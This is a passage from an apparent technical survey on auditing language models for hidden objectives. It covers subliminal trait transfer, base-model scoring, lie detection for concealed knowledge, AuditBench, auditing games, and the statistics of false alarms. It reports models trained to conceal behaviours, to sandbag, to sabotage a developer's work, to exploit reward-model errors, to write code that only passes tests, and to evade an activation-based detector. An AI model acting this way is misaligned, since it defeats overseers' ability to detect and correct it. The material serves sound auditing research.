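Sometimes an auditor's detector cannot pick up a difference, even though the difference is neither rare nor hard to compute. The clearest example may be subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and which Amram (2026) describes in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*. Cloud and colleagues gave a model a system prompt telling it that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the lists. The student acquired a preference for owls, although the lists had no obvious connection with them. The numbers must therefore have differed somehow from what a model without the prompt would have written. But when Cloud and colleagues asked a language model to tell apart lists from models with different traits, it could not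 do so to any useful extent.

Cloud and colleagues found the transfer weak or absent when the two models came from different base models. (A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as a chat assistant.) According to Amram, later work by Tang and colleagues found that the transfer can occur despite differences in starting weights, training data, size and architecture, though it often works better in one direction than the other. The transfer can also fail between closely matched models. When Amram fine-tuned students on lists from a version of the same model that favoured owls, the students named owls as their favourite animal at most 2 percent of the time.

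Amram also reviews several partial explanations. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to a few tokens on which models with different traits disagree. Blank and colleagues found that a system prompt shifts a model's activations in a consistent direction, and that the resulting change in output is partly shared across models and partly specific to one. Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest that different models respond alike because they have learned the same statistical relationships from natural text. These explanations are compatible, and none requires the lists to contain a coded message.

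### Scoring responses with a base model

Amram shows that a base model can detect such traits without any further training. The auditor writes two short descriptions of an assistant, a and b, such as one that loves owls and one that loves trains. The auditor puts each description above the prompt Q in turn and computes

log P(R | a, Q) − log P(R | b, Q),

where P is the probability that the base model gives to the response R. A positive score favours a. With several responses, the auditor adds up the scores. The audited model has to provide only text, because the log-probabilities come from a base model on the auditor's own computer.

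The results use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

The responses came from Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, its system prompt gave it a secret desire to harm the user, along with an instruction to act helpfully because the situation offered no opportunity for harm. It then answered questions about everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after receiving too much change. Amram removed answers that contained suspicious words or that a judge model could distinguish from an ordinary assistant's. For comparison, Olmo 3 itself and GPT-4.1 received the two candidate system prompts and had to identify which one had produced each answer.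 The table gives the AUC for groups of 30 responses.

| Hidden prompts | Type of response | Base model | Better of the two prompted classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves owls or loves trains | Numbers | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Loves owls or loves eagles | Numbers | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Loves owls or loves trains | Text | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Loves owls or no hidden prompt | Text | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Secret harm or no hidden prompt | Text | 0.94 | 0.48 |
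| Secret harm or secret friendship | Text | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Secret harm or secret friendship | Numbers | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The base model's advantage is greatest for secret harm in text. It is small for owls and eagles in lists of numbers, and none of the detectors could find the secret intentions in numbers. Where a difference is easy to see, a prompted classifier can do as well as the base model. For example, the owl-loving model used the word "I" in 56 percent of its text answers, compared with 4 percent for the model without a hidden prompt.

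Most of the base model's success comes from adding up weak evidence. For owls and trains, a single list of numbers gave an AUC of 0.62. If the scores are independent and follow normal distributions with equal spread, adding 30 of them raises the AUC to about 0.95, close to the 0.96 that Amram observed. An auditor who looked at the lists one by one could easily conclude that they contained no evidence of the property.

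The two prompted classifiers failed in a different way when distinguishing an owl-loving model's numbers from those of a model without a hidden prompt. Their AUCs were 0.02 and 0.21, compared with 0.70 for the base model. A classifier with an AUC of 0.02 is highly sensitive to the difference, but it ranks nearly every pair the wrong way round, and an auditor without labelled examples could not know to reverse its answers.

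The generating model's probabilities set an upper limit on how well any test can perform. Neyman and Pearson proved that, at a given false positive rate, no test between two fully specified distributions has more power than one based on the ratio of their probabilities. Amram computed this ratio by giving Olmo 3 the real system prompts and measuring the probability it assigned to each response, instead of asking it for a verdict. Ten responses were enough to distinguish the owl and eagle prompts perfectly. The responses contained ample evidence, but the same model did not use it when asked to name the prompt.

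### How far could an auditor rely on it?

The auditor can use a base model from a different family. Qwen 2.5's base model separated Olmo's secret-harm answers from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.82. The chat version of Qwen reached only 0.61, even with the exact system prompts. Amram suggests that base models resemble one another because they learn to predict similar collections of text, while later training differs more between companies.

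The auditor does need the right hypotheses. Given 30 answers and six possible system prompts, the base model picked the right prompt 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing. A vague description is less useful. A description that said only that the assistant had a hidden intention it could not act on separated the secret-harm answers from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.95. But it also perfectly separated the owl-loving answers from ordinary ones, although nothing in the owl prompt was secret. The vague description seems to detect that the model had some system prompt, regardless of its content.

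A high AUC also does not give the auditor a threshold with a known false positive rate. The scores overstate the evidence if the auditor reads them as true log-likelihood ratios. Amram could correct this by sampling the audited model under each hypothesis, which an outside auditor may be unable to do. All the hidden intentions came from system prompts given to models with about 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to a goal trained into a larger model.

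### Does the model know the answer?

A model that answers an exam question wrongly may not know the answer or may be concealing it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) compares internal and black-box methods for telling these cases apart. The internal method is based on a police technique in which the examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one.

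The auditor starts with multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything. The auditor records the activations at the last token of each option, then averages the difference between the activations for the correct option and those for the incorrect ones. This average is a direction in activation space. For a new question, the option whose activations lie furthest along this direction is the one the model appears to recognise as correct. If the model gives a different answer, the gap between the two options along this direction measures how likely the model is to be concealing something. The black-box method instead uses features of the model's output, such as its confidence in its answer.

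Dingeto applied both methods to three versions of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The table gives the AUC for separating concealed answers from answers the model never knew.

| Version of the model | Internal | Black-box | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly unless the prompt begins with a trigger | 0.72 | 0.65 | Not reported |
| Trained to answer well only with a password | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
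| After circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

These results are less stark than Dingeto's starting claim that outputs alone cannot distinguish concealment from ignorance. The black-box method did well on the second and third versions because those versions gave their wrong answers with low confidence. It matched the internal method on the third. Combining the methods gave the best results on both, so the activations contained information that the black-box features lacked.

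The internal method had a clearer advantage when the model concealed its knowledge confidently. In another experiment, Dingeto told the model to answer wrongly and compared its responses with honest answers to the same questions. As the model's confidence in its wrong answers rose, the black-box method's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the internal method's stayed near 0.95. This experiment used only one model and one way of inducing concealment. A black-box detector that used other features or follow-up questions might have done better.

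The internal method also has limits. To detect concealment, the auditor needs access to the activations and a copy of the model from before the developer modified it. A developer can also train a model to evade the method. Dingeto trained a model to conceal its answers while suppressing the difference in activations between correct and incorrect options. The method then identified the concealed answer 34 percent of the time, little better than its 31 percent on questions whose answers the model had not learned. With the trigger, the model still answered 71 percent of the questions correctly.

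## What can be tested when the auditor does not know which property to look for?

Most of the tests so far start from a named property. Even when a base model detected a hidden love of owls, the auditor first had to describe an owl-loving assistant. An auditor with no particular suspicion has to form a hypothesis, usually by sending varied prompts and looking for something odd in the responses. Those responses are poor evidence for the hypothesis, because the auditor chose it to fit them.

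### Fourteen tests on a harmless model

Suppose an auditor tests a harmless model for 14 hidden behaviours, each time with a false positive rate of 5 percent. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51.

An auditor who reports whichever test rejects will wrongly accuse about half of all harmless models.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false positive rate among the tests, so each p-value must be below 0.05/14, or 0.0036. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 5 percent, even if the tests are dependent. The correction reduces power. In the brand audit with 20 replies, the auditor would need 17 replies naming brand A instead of 15, and the power to detect an 80 percent preference would fall from 0.80 to 0.41.

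Holm's method recovers some of that power. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/14, the next smallest with 0.05/13 and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. If the two smallest are 0.001 and 0.0037 and the rest are large, Bonferroni rejects one null hypothesis and Holm rejects two, with the same guarantee.

### Confirming a suspicion on fresh prompts

Both corrections require the number of tests, which an auditor doesn't know when they have no particular property in mind. Someone reading the shopping assistant's 20 replies this way could notice any of perhaps 100 features, such as an exclamation mark or a mention of delivery times. If each feature appears in half of all replies, independently of the others, then on average about two of the 100 will appear in at least 15 of these 20 replies by chance. The probability that at least one does is 88 percent.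 A reader who notices one of them may believe that they have tested only one hypothesis.

The simpler remedy is to collect new data. The auditor writes down the suspicion, the scoring rule and the threshold before sending 20 new prompts. The false positive rate of this second test is 2.1 percent however long the search took, because the new replies weren't used to choose the feature. An auditor who tests three suspicions this way corrects for three tests instead of 100. Black-box auditors can do this more easily than most researchers, since new replies usually cost little.

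To confirm a suspicion, the auditor needs new prompts as well as new replies. If the suspicion came from a conversation about kettles, repeating that conversation can show only that the model reliably favours brand A when asked about that kettle. If the confirmation fails and the auditor changes the hypothesis, the auditor has used those replies for searching and needs another set of new prompts to test the revised hypothesis.

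### Searching by comparing two models

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a language model that searches for differences between two other models. Over at most ten turns, this agent writes its own prompts, requests up to five responses from each model and decides what to try next. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. Across 50 runs with different starting prompts, it found differences that an auditor would be unlikely to think of testing for. For example, when asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly named the hero Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the names.

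The team also ran the agent on two copies of the same model, so any difference it reported was a false positive. The false positive rate was generally low. The agent proposes and checks differences in the same conversation, and the team expects that giving these jobs to separate agents would substantially reduce false positives.

In another experiment, one of the two models followed a secret instruction, such as replying in French, but only if the prompt met a condition, such as having fewer than 30 words. The agent was much better at identifying the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. One condition was that the prompt contained spelling errors, but none of the 50 starting prompts had any. In one run with this condition, the agent missed the planted behaviour and instead reported that the models gave different answers when asked whether they were Gemini.

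### A blind auditing game with people

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) tested whether researchers could find a concealed objective without knowing what it was. Developers often train chat assistants to give responses that score highly with a second model, called a reward model. The organisers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

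The model also exploited errors that it had not practised exploiting. The organisers took this as evidence that it had a general objective of getting high ratings from reward models, although whether a "goal" is a definite property of a model is a separate question. They trained the model never to admit the reason for its behaviour.

Four teams then investigated the model. After an open-ended phase, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that succeeded all had a sample of the training data, and the team that failed had none.

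Teams found many oddities through conversation alone, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, but the model gave only vague excuses when asked about them. They made the most progress after finding the documents about reward models in the training data, because they could then read the list of errors or ask the model for everything it knew about them. One researcher on the best-performing team found the documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into interpretable features. Searching the training data for passages similar in meaning to the researcher's prompt worked equally well.

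The result is weak statistical evidence that access to training data matters, because if exactly one of the four teams was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without data. The teams' accounts of how they found the answer are better evidence. They also show how artificial the task was, since few real models will have a small part of their training data that explains everything wrong with them. Anthropic later repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, and simple black-box methods failed to uncover the objective in that model too.

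### AuditBench

A game with people is hard to repeat because the players cannot forget the answer, a problem that automated investigators avoid. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one such agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

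Each behaviour appears in four models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Two were trained on transcripts that demonstrate the behaviour, and two on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model not to admit the behaviour. One version of this training used only examples of evasive replies, and a stricter version also penalised admissions.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, worked until it had written 25,000 tokens, then narrowed its findings to at most ten guesses. A judge model, which can itself make mistakes, counted the run as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, so the success rate for each set comes from 896 runs. The investigator could always chat with the model, and most sets added one other tool.

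| Tool added to chat | Successful runs (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0 |
| User messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6 |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

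In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. Prefilling makes it begin its response with chosen words, such as "My real goal is to". These methods can reveal information that the model learned to withhold when replying as an assistant. With user sampling, the model that flatters Anthropic's staff tended to write messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then checked how the model treated users from different companies. For one version of the model, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

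Sheshadri and colleagues count all three as black-box methods, but they require control over how the conversation is formatted, which many public interfaces do not offer. The 35.5 percent figure is more relevant to an auditor who can only send ordinary prompts.

The five white-box tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against admissions. Their average success rate there was 46.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. On models with the stricter training, the white-box tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than chat. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3 percent on the easiest models and 22.2 percent on the hardest, which had learned from transcripts and received the stricter training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so the success rates depend heavily on how the researchers planted them.

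### Why good tools did not always help

Some tools reliably produced evidence of a behaviour when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them alone, yet did not improve the agent's success rate. One reason was that the agent neglected them. When it had text completion without the helper model, it never used the tool in two thirds of runs. Adding the helper model, which generated up to 100 varied prompts at once, fixed this.

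Other tools gave the agent false leads. Models steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults they did not have. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it sent the model about a third as many prompts of its own as it did without them, and in half of these runs it used those prompts to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

The agent also failed to form the right hypothesis from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries explicitly described this, but the agent reported flattery instead.

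### Hints and reference models

A hint can greatly narrow an auditor's search. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an exercise in which one team trained two similar models, only one of which had learned a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team had to identify that model. The two models performed almost identically on ordinary data. The paper reports that when the models were convolutional networks, a type often used for images, auditors with hints picked the right model every time using methods based on adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail). Few of these techniques worked on language models, where auditors needed some hint about the kind of input that brought out the behaviour before standard black-box and white-box methods could reveal it.

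Hints help so much because they save the auditor a long search for a rare trigger. When an auditor succeeds only with a hint, the result shows that the auditor could confirm a suspicion, but gives little evidence of whether the auditor would have formed that suspicion without it.

A reference model can partly replace a hint by showing where the audited model is unusual. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two such methods on AuditBench. One isolates the main direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights. It greatly improved results on models trained on documents but hardly helped on those trained on transcripts. The other compares the audited model's scores for each possible next token with the reference model's, and amplifies the differences as it generates text. It performed about as well as the first method, and still worked when the reference was a model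 with a safety prompt instead of the original base model. The paper calls this method black-box, but it needs token scores, which many interfaces don't provide.

### What do the success rates measure?

AuditBench tells its agent that the model has a planted behaviour and encourages the agent to finish with close to ten candidates. An agent given the same instructions would probably list several faults in an unmodified model too. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the agent's success rate is comparable to statistical power, but there is no matching false positive rate.

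Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because an agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 71 percent of the time without sending a prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not receive the list, but the list is now public, and future investigating models may have been trained on it.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. *Diff Mining* (2026) reviews work by Minder and colleagues, who argue that models fine-tuned for one narrow purpose are unrealistically easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, while a behaviour that emerges over a long training run may be more diffuse.

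Planted behaviours may also be harder to find, because researchers deliberately train the models to hide them. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered an accidental defect in their own models when they had a judge model scan 11,060 transcripts for behaviours other than the planted ones. In about 20 percent of the transcripts, the audited model finished its reply and then wrote the user's next message. The cause was a bug in the data for the stricter training, so they corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The scan had flagged other oddities too, but these appeared in less than 1 percent of about 17,000 new responses. Without checking the new responses, the researchers might have reported several defects instead of one.

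Planting a behaviour usually changes other things about the model. Google DeepMind ran its agent on a version of Gemma 2 that other researchers had trained to assume the user was female. The agent reported that this version gave shorter answers with less formatting and was less likely to say it was an AI. Several of these differences held up in spot checks, but the agent never found the assumption about gender. The audit failed when scored against the planted behaviour, although the agent had described real effects of the training. An audit can also appear to succeed by destroying the behaviour. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that methods that fine-tune the audited model may erase what the researchers planted.

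### False alarms on harmless models

A few exercises have included harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors had to say which of five models were hiding their abilities. In the first phase, working mainly from transcripts and prompts, they judged only one model correctly and flagged all three harmless ones. To cause false alarms, the opposing team had given two of the harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning.

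*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to conceal it, and added two harmless models to the test. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly. The agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had produced clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were lost when it averaged and summarised about 2,100 transcripts, many of which contained unrelated misbehaviour. The human found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

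Neither exercise included enough harmless models to estimate the false positive rate precisely. With no false alarms on two harmless models, the upper 95 percent confidence limit is 78 percent, by the same calculation as for zero detections. With three false alarms on three models, the lower limit is 37 percent. The false positive rate could therefore be the same in both exercises, even before allowing for the decoys in the first.

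Google DeepMind tested an agent on two identical models. This test is easy to repeat many times, but it covers only false positives caused by chance, not those that occur when an auditor mistakes a real but harmless difference for a sign of a hidden objective.

### How often is a positive result right?

Hidden objectives are presumably rare, so most positive results may be wrong, as in the earlier example of a classifier trained on labelled models. Suppose 1 percent of models have a hidden objective, and a test has 80 percent power and a 5 percent false positive rate. Among 10,000 models, the test flags 80 of the 100 affected models and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only about 14 percent of positive results are correct.

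The calculation is easier to extend using odds:

odds after a positive result = odds before × power / false positive rate.

Here the odds are 1/99 before the test and 1/99 × 16 = 0.16 afterwards, which is again a probability of 14 percent. In a game where three of five models are saboteurs, the odds start at 3 to 2. The same test raises them to 24 to 1, so a positive result is right 96 percent of the time. An auditor with an excellent record in such games could be wrong about most of the models they flag in practice.

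Running 14 such tests and flagging a model if any test is positive raises the false positive rate to 51 percent, and fewer than 2 percent of flagged models would then have a hidden objective. Low power also weakens the evidence. If a single test had 22 percent power, about the average success rate on AuditBench's hardest models, a positive result would be right 4 percent of the time. A negative result would lower the probability of a hidden objective only from 1 percent to 0.8 percent.

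For half of the positive results to be right, a test with 80 percent power would need a false positive rate of about 0.8 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is that low, researchers would have to run the whole audit on about 370 harmless models with no false positives. Automated agents could run that many audits, but teams of people probably could not.

If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, two positive results would raise the probability to 72 percent. Using fresh prompts makes chance errors independent, but it does not help if the first result was triggered by something real and harmless. A model that puts chocolate in omelettes because D contained many dessert recipes will do so again on fresh prompts, and an auditor looking for a hidden objective would make the same mistake again.

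## What if the property is not a well-defined variable inside the model?

A "hidden objective" is a description that an auditor gives to a pattern of responses, unlike the presence of chocolate in an omelette, which anyone can check. A causal graph takes its variables as given, so drawing the hidden property H as a node assumes that every model has a definite value of H. Training adjusts the weights W until the outputs score well, without labelling any part of W as a goal, a belief or a concept. An auditor may therefore find that several goals fit the same behaviour, that changing H has no single effect, that the data cannot show which hidden variables produced them, or that H is a category the auditor made up while reading the outputs.

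### One policy, many goals

Suppose the shopping assistant's policy is to recommend brand B to ordinary customers and brand A to customers planning a wedding. To explain this policy by a goal, the auditor also has to say how the assistant turns the goal into recommendations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this procedure a planner. They were asking how a machine could infer people's preferences from their behaviour, but an auditor trying to infer a machine's preferences faces the same difficulty.

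A goal gives each possible recommendation a score. The table applies three of their pairs of goal and planner to the assistant.

| Planner | Scores with an ordinary customer | Scores with a wedding customer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the scores and follows the policy | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 0 |
| Picks the highest score | A: 0, B: 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| Picks the lowest score | A: 0, B: −1 | A: −1, B: 0 |

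In all three pairs, the assistant recommends B to ordinary customers and A to wedding customers. The first assistant has no preferences, the second always does what is best by its own goal, and the third always does what is worst by its own goal.

Explanations that look less contrived than these, and that an auditor would take seriously, can also share a policy. The assistant might have a concealed goal of selling as much of brand A as possible, with a planner that pushes A only on customers who are too busy to compare prices. Or it might have the goal of helping customers, with a planner that mistakenly treats A as the better choice for weddings.

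Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any goal, some planner would turn that goal into that policy. More prompts cannot help, because they already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. An auditor therefore cannot identify a model's goal from its responses without assuming something about the planner.

### Does simplicity settle the choice?

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair of planner and goal by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The program for the simplest pair that produces the policy can be extended to output any of the three pairs in the table. The extended program runs the planner on the goal to get the policy, then turns the policy into the other pair with a few more lines of code. If the original program takes a million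 bits and the extra code takes 500, none of the three pairs needs more than 1,000,500 bits, so a preference for short programs can't rule them out.

Simplicity also cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. It takes little extra code to reverse the sign of every score and make the planner pursue the reverse of whatever goal it receives. A description of an assistant that competently helps its customers is therefore about as long as one of an assistant that tries to harm them and always fails.

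This is enough to show that simplicity alone does not settle the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann also make the stronger claim that simplicity favours the degenerate pairs over any reasonable explanation. That requires reasonable explanations to be much longer, which they only conjecture. They argue that a reasonable explanation of a person's behaviour must state how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it must explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their own answers. These arguments are plausible for people, but the behaviour of an assistant trained for one narrow purpose might have a short, reasonable explanation. Program length also depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make any chosen pair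 the shortest.

They propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about goals or planners that no observation can supply. People often agree about what somebody else wants, so people must already share some of these assumptions. An auditor can state such assumptions openly. For example, assuming that the assistant knows the two brands are equivalent rules out the innocent mistake about weddings. The auditor could ask the assistant to compare the brands, but treating its answer as evidence requires also assuming that it answers sincerely.

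### Does goal-directedness depend on the observer?

Armstrong and Mindermann write as if a person has a true goal that observers struggle to find. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that having such a goal is an objective fact. They examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is more goal-directed the better we can predict its decisions by assuming it pursues some goal. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze scores higher than one that wanders at random.

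If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that isn't. Rajcic and Søgaard think researchers could fix such problems, perhaps by first measuring what the system can do. They think it is harder to decide how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, and all three goals predict the same path. Similarly, "promote brand A" and "promote whichever brand earns the shop more" predict the same recommendations as long as A has the higher margin. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the measure describes how well a system fits the observer's modelling framework, rather than a property of the system alone.

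Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a model. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function, so raw weights are hard to classify. They acknowledge that the problem may lie with the classifiers.

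A defender of the measure can reply that it is still useful, and Rajcic and Søgaard largely agree if its users state their assumptions. The observer chooses the candidate goals, but anyone who uses the same candidates and framework will get the same score. The model's responses do not depend on the observer. An auditor can also replace the claim that a model "has a concealed goal of selling brand A" with the testable claim that it "recommends A in most conversations that mention a wedding, even when B is cheaper".

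The replacement is less useful for predicting behaviour in situations nobody has tested, which was the point of finding a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard propose simulating those situations and watching what the system does. That works only if the simulation resembles actual use, and they concede that actual use will keep changing.

### Two kinds of cholesterol

Even a measurable variable may be too coarse to have a definite effect. In a 2004 example by Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, researchers ask how total cholesterol affects heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of two main kinds, LDL and HDL. In the example, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it.

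Suppose each unit of LDL raises a risk score by 2 and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. Raising total cholesterol by 10 units then raises the score by 20 if the increase is all LDL, lowers it by 10 if it is all HDL, and raises it by 5 if it is half of each, so raising total cholesterol by 10 has no single effect. A randomised trial would correctly estimate the effect of one diet, but another diet that raised the total by the same amount could have the opposite effect.

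A name in a prompt similarly combines several cues. Changing an applicant's name from Jack to Lakisha changes the apparent gender and race, and may also suggest a different age, social class or region. Randomly assigning the names makes this a valid test of the name change, but it does not show which cues the model responded to. A different pair of names could change the cues in other proportions.

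### Prompt edits compared with internal steering

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, tried to avoid this problem by changing the concept inside the model. They looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates feminine from masculine text. They gave the model a loan applicant's profile that did not state gender. They then removed the activations' existing component along that direction and added λ times the direction, with λ running from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The steering score is the slope of the model's prediction with respect to λ.

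The table compares this score with two kinds of prompt edit on 1,000 loan applications. The figures for edits are the predicted probability of bad credit for women minus that for men, in percentage points. Cyberey and colleagues derived the steering direction twice, each time from a different collection of text.

| Model | Gender stated | Strongly gendered names | Steering, first collection | Steering, second collection |
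|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

Steering and strongly gendered names both suggest that Llama rates women as safer borrowers, but an auditor who changed only the stated gender would conclude that it barely distinguishes men from women. The effect sizes are not strictly comparable, because the steering score is the change per unit of λ, not a difference between two groups.

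Cyberey and colleagues see this as evidence that steering reveals bias that ordinary black-box tests miss. But changing the names is also a black-box test, and for Llama it showed most of the same effect. The size of that effect depended on the choice of names, and it shrank from −4.26 to −0.54 when they included all but the most ambiguous ones.

The edits gave much more conflicting results in a second task, in which models decided whether to convict a defendant based on one quoted remark. In all four models, stating that the defendant was Black rather than white lowered the conviction rate by 6 to 15 points. Steering towards the model's representation of Black speakers raised the rate. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, stating that the defendant was Black lowered the rate by 14.7 points, while quoting African American dialect instead of mainstream English raised it by 2.9. Steering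 gave a score of 19.7 with one collection of text and 4.6 with the other.

Cyberey and colleagues take the disagreement between the two edits as a sign that black-box tests are unreliable. The cholesterol example suggests that both results could instead be correct, because a model may favour defendants whom the prompt describes as Black and also penalise the dialect. "The effect of race" would then have no single value. Steering has the same problem, because a direction derived from dialect samples may combine race with other features of those samples. Steering also assumes that the model represents the concept along a single direction, which is not true of every concept.

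They checked for side effects in the credit task by measuring what share of the variation in the predictions each of the applicant's other details explained. Adding names changed these shares by up to 0.07, stating the gender by up to 0.02, and steering by no more than 0.01. Names therefore seem to change more than just gender, and steering may be a cleaner manipulation for an auditor with access to the activations.

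A black-box auditor can avoid the ambiguity by reporting the effect of the edit, such as "changing Jack to Lakisha", instead of the effect of race or gender. That may be enough for a complaint about discrimination against people with certain names. To defend a broader claim, the auditor can try several edits that share the intended cue but differ in other cues. If they all give similar results, the coarse variable is good enough for the purpose. The loan results are fairly similar across edits for three of the four models, but the conviction results are not.

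### Latent variables that no data can separate

An auditor might hope to discover the right variables from the data instead of choosing them in advance. A latent variable is one that influences the data but does not appear in them. Machine learning researchers have tried to build disentangled representations, in which each number a system learns tracks one latent variable, such as the position or colour of an object in a picture.

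Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible from unlabelled data without further assumptions. The simplest case has two latent variables. Suppose each model in a large collection has a preference for brand A, H₁, and a degree of formality, H₂. Across the collection, they are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Now define

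K₁ = (H₁ + H₂)/√2 and K₂ = (H₁ − H₂)/√2.

K₁ and K₂ are also independent and standard normal. Since H₁ = (K₁ + K₂)/√2 and H₂ = (K₁ − K₂)/√2, any rule that produces responses from H₁ and H₂ can be rewritten to use K₁ and K₂. The responses have the same distribution under both rules, so we can't distinguish the two accounts from responses, however many we collect. Yet one account has a variable for preferring brand A, while the other has only two mixtures of preference and formality.

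The theorem applies to any two or more independent latent variables whose distribution has a density, and it does not depend on the symmetry of the normal distribution. For any such set of variables, there are infinitely many other sets with the same distribution in which each new variable depends on all the old ones.

The problem is how to name the variables, since K₁ and K₂ together contain all the information in H₁ and H₂. An embedding that mixes the variables in this way can therefore still be sufficient for testing a property the auditor has already named.

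Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they could not reliably pick out the well-disentangled models without labels for the true variables.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) lists what could remove the obstacle: explicit supervision, implicit supervision, or assumptions built into the method that suit the data. Explicit supervision might be a set of models with known values of H₁, and implicit supervision might be pairs of models that differ in only one respect. For example, if two copies of a model differ by one unit of H₁ and have the same H₂, their values of K₁ and K₂ both differ by 0.71. An auditor who knows that only one thing changed can then reject K₁ and K₂ as the variables. The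 theorem also does not rule out success in practice, because real data may have structure that happens to favour the right variables.

### Would access to the internals help?

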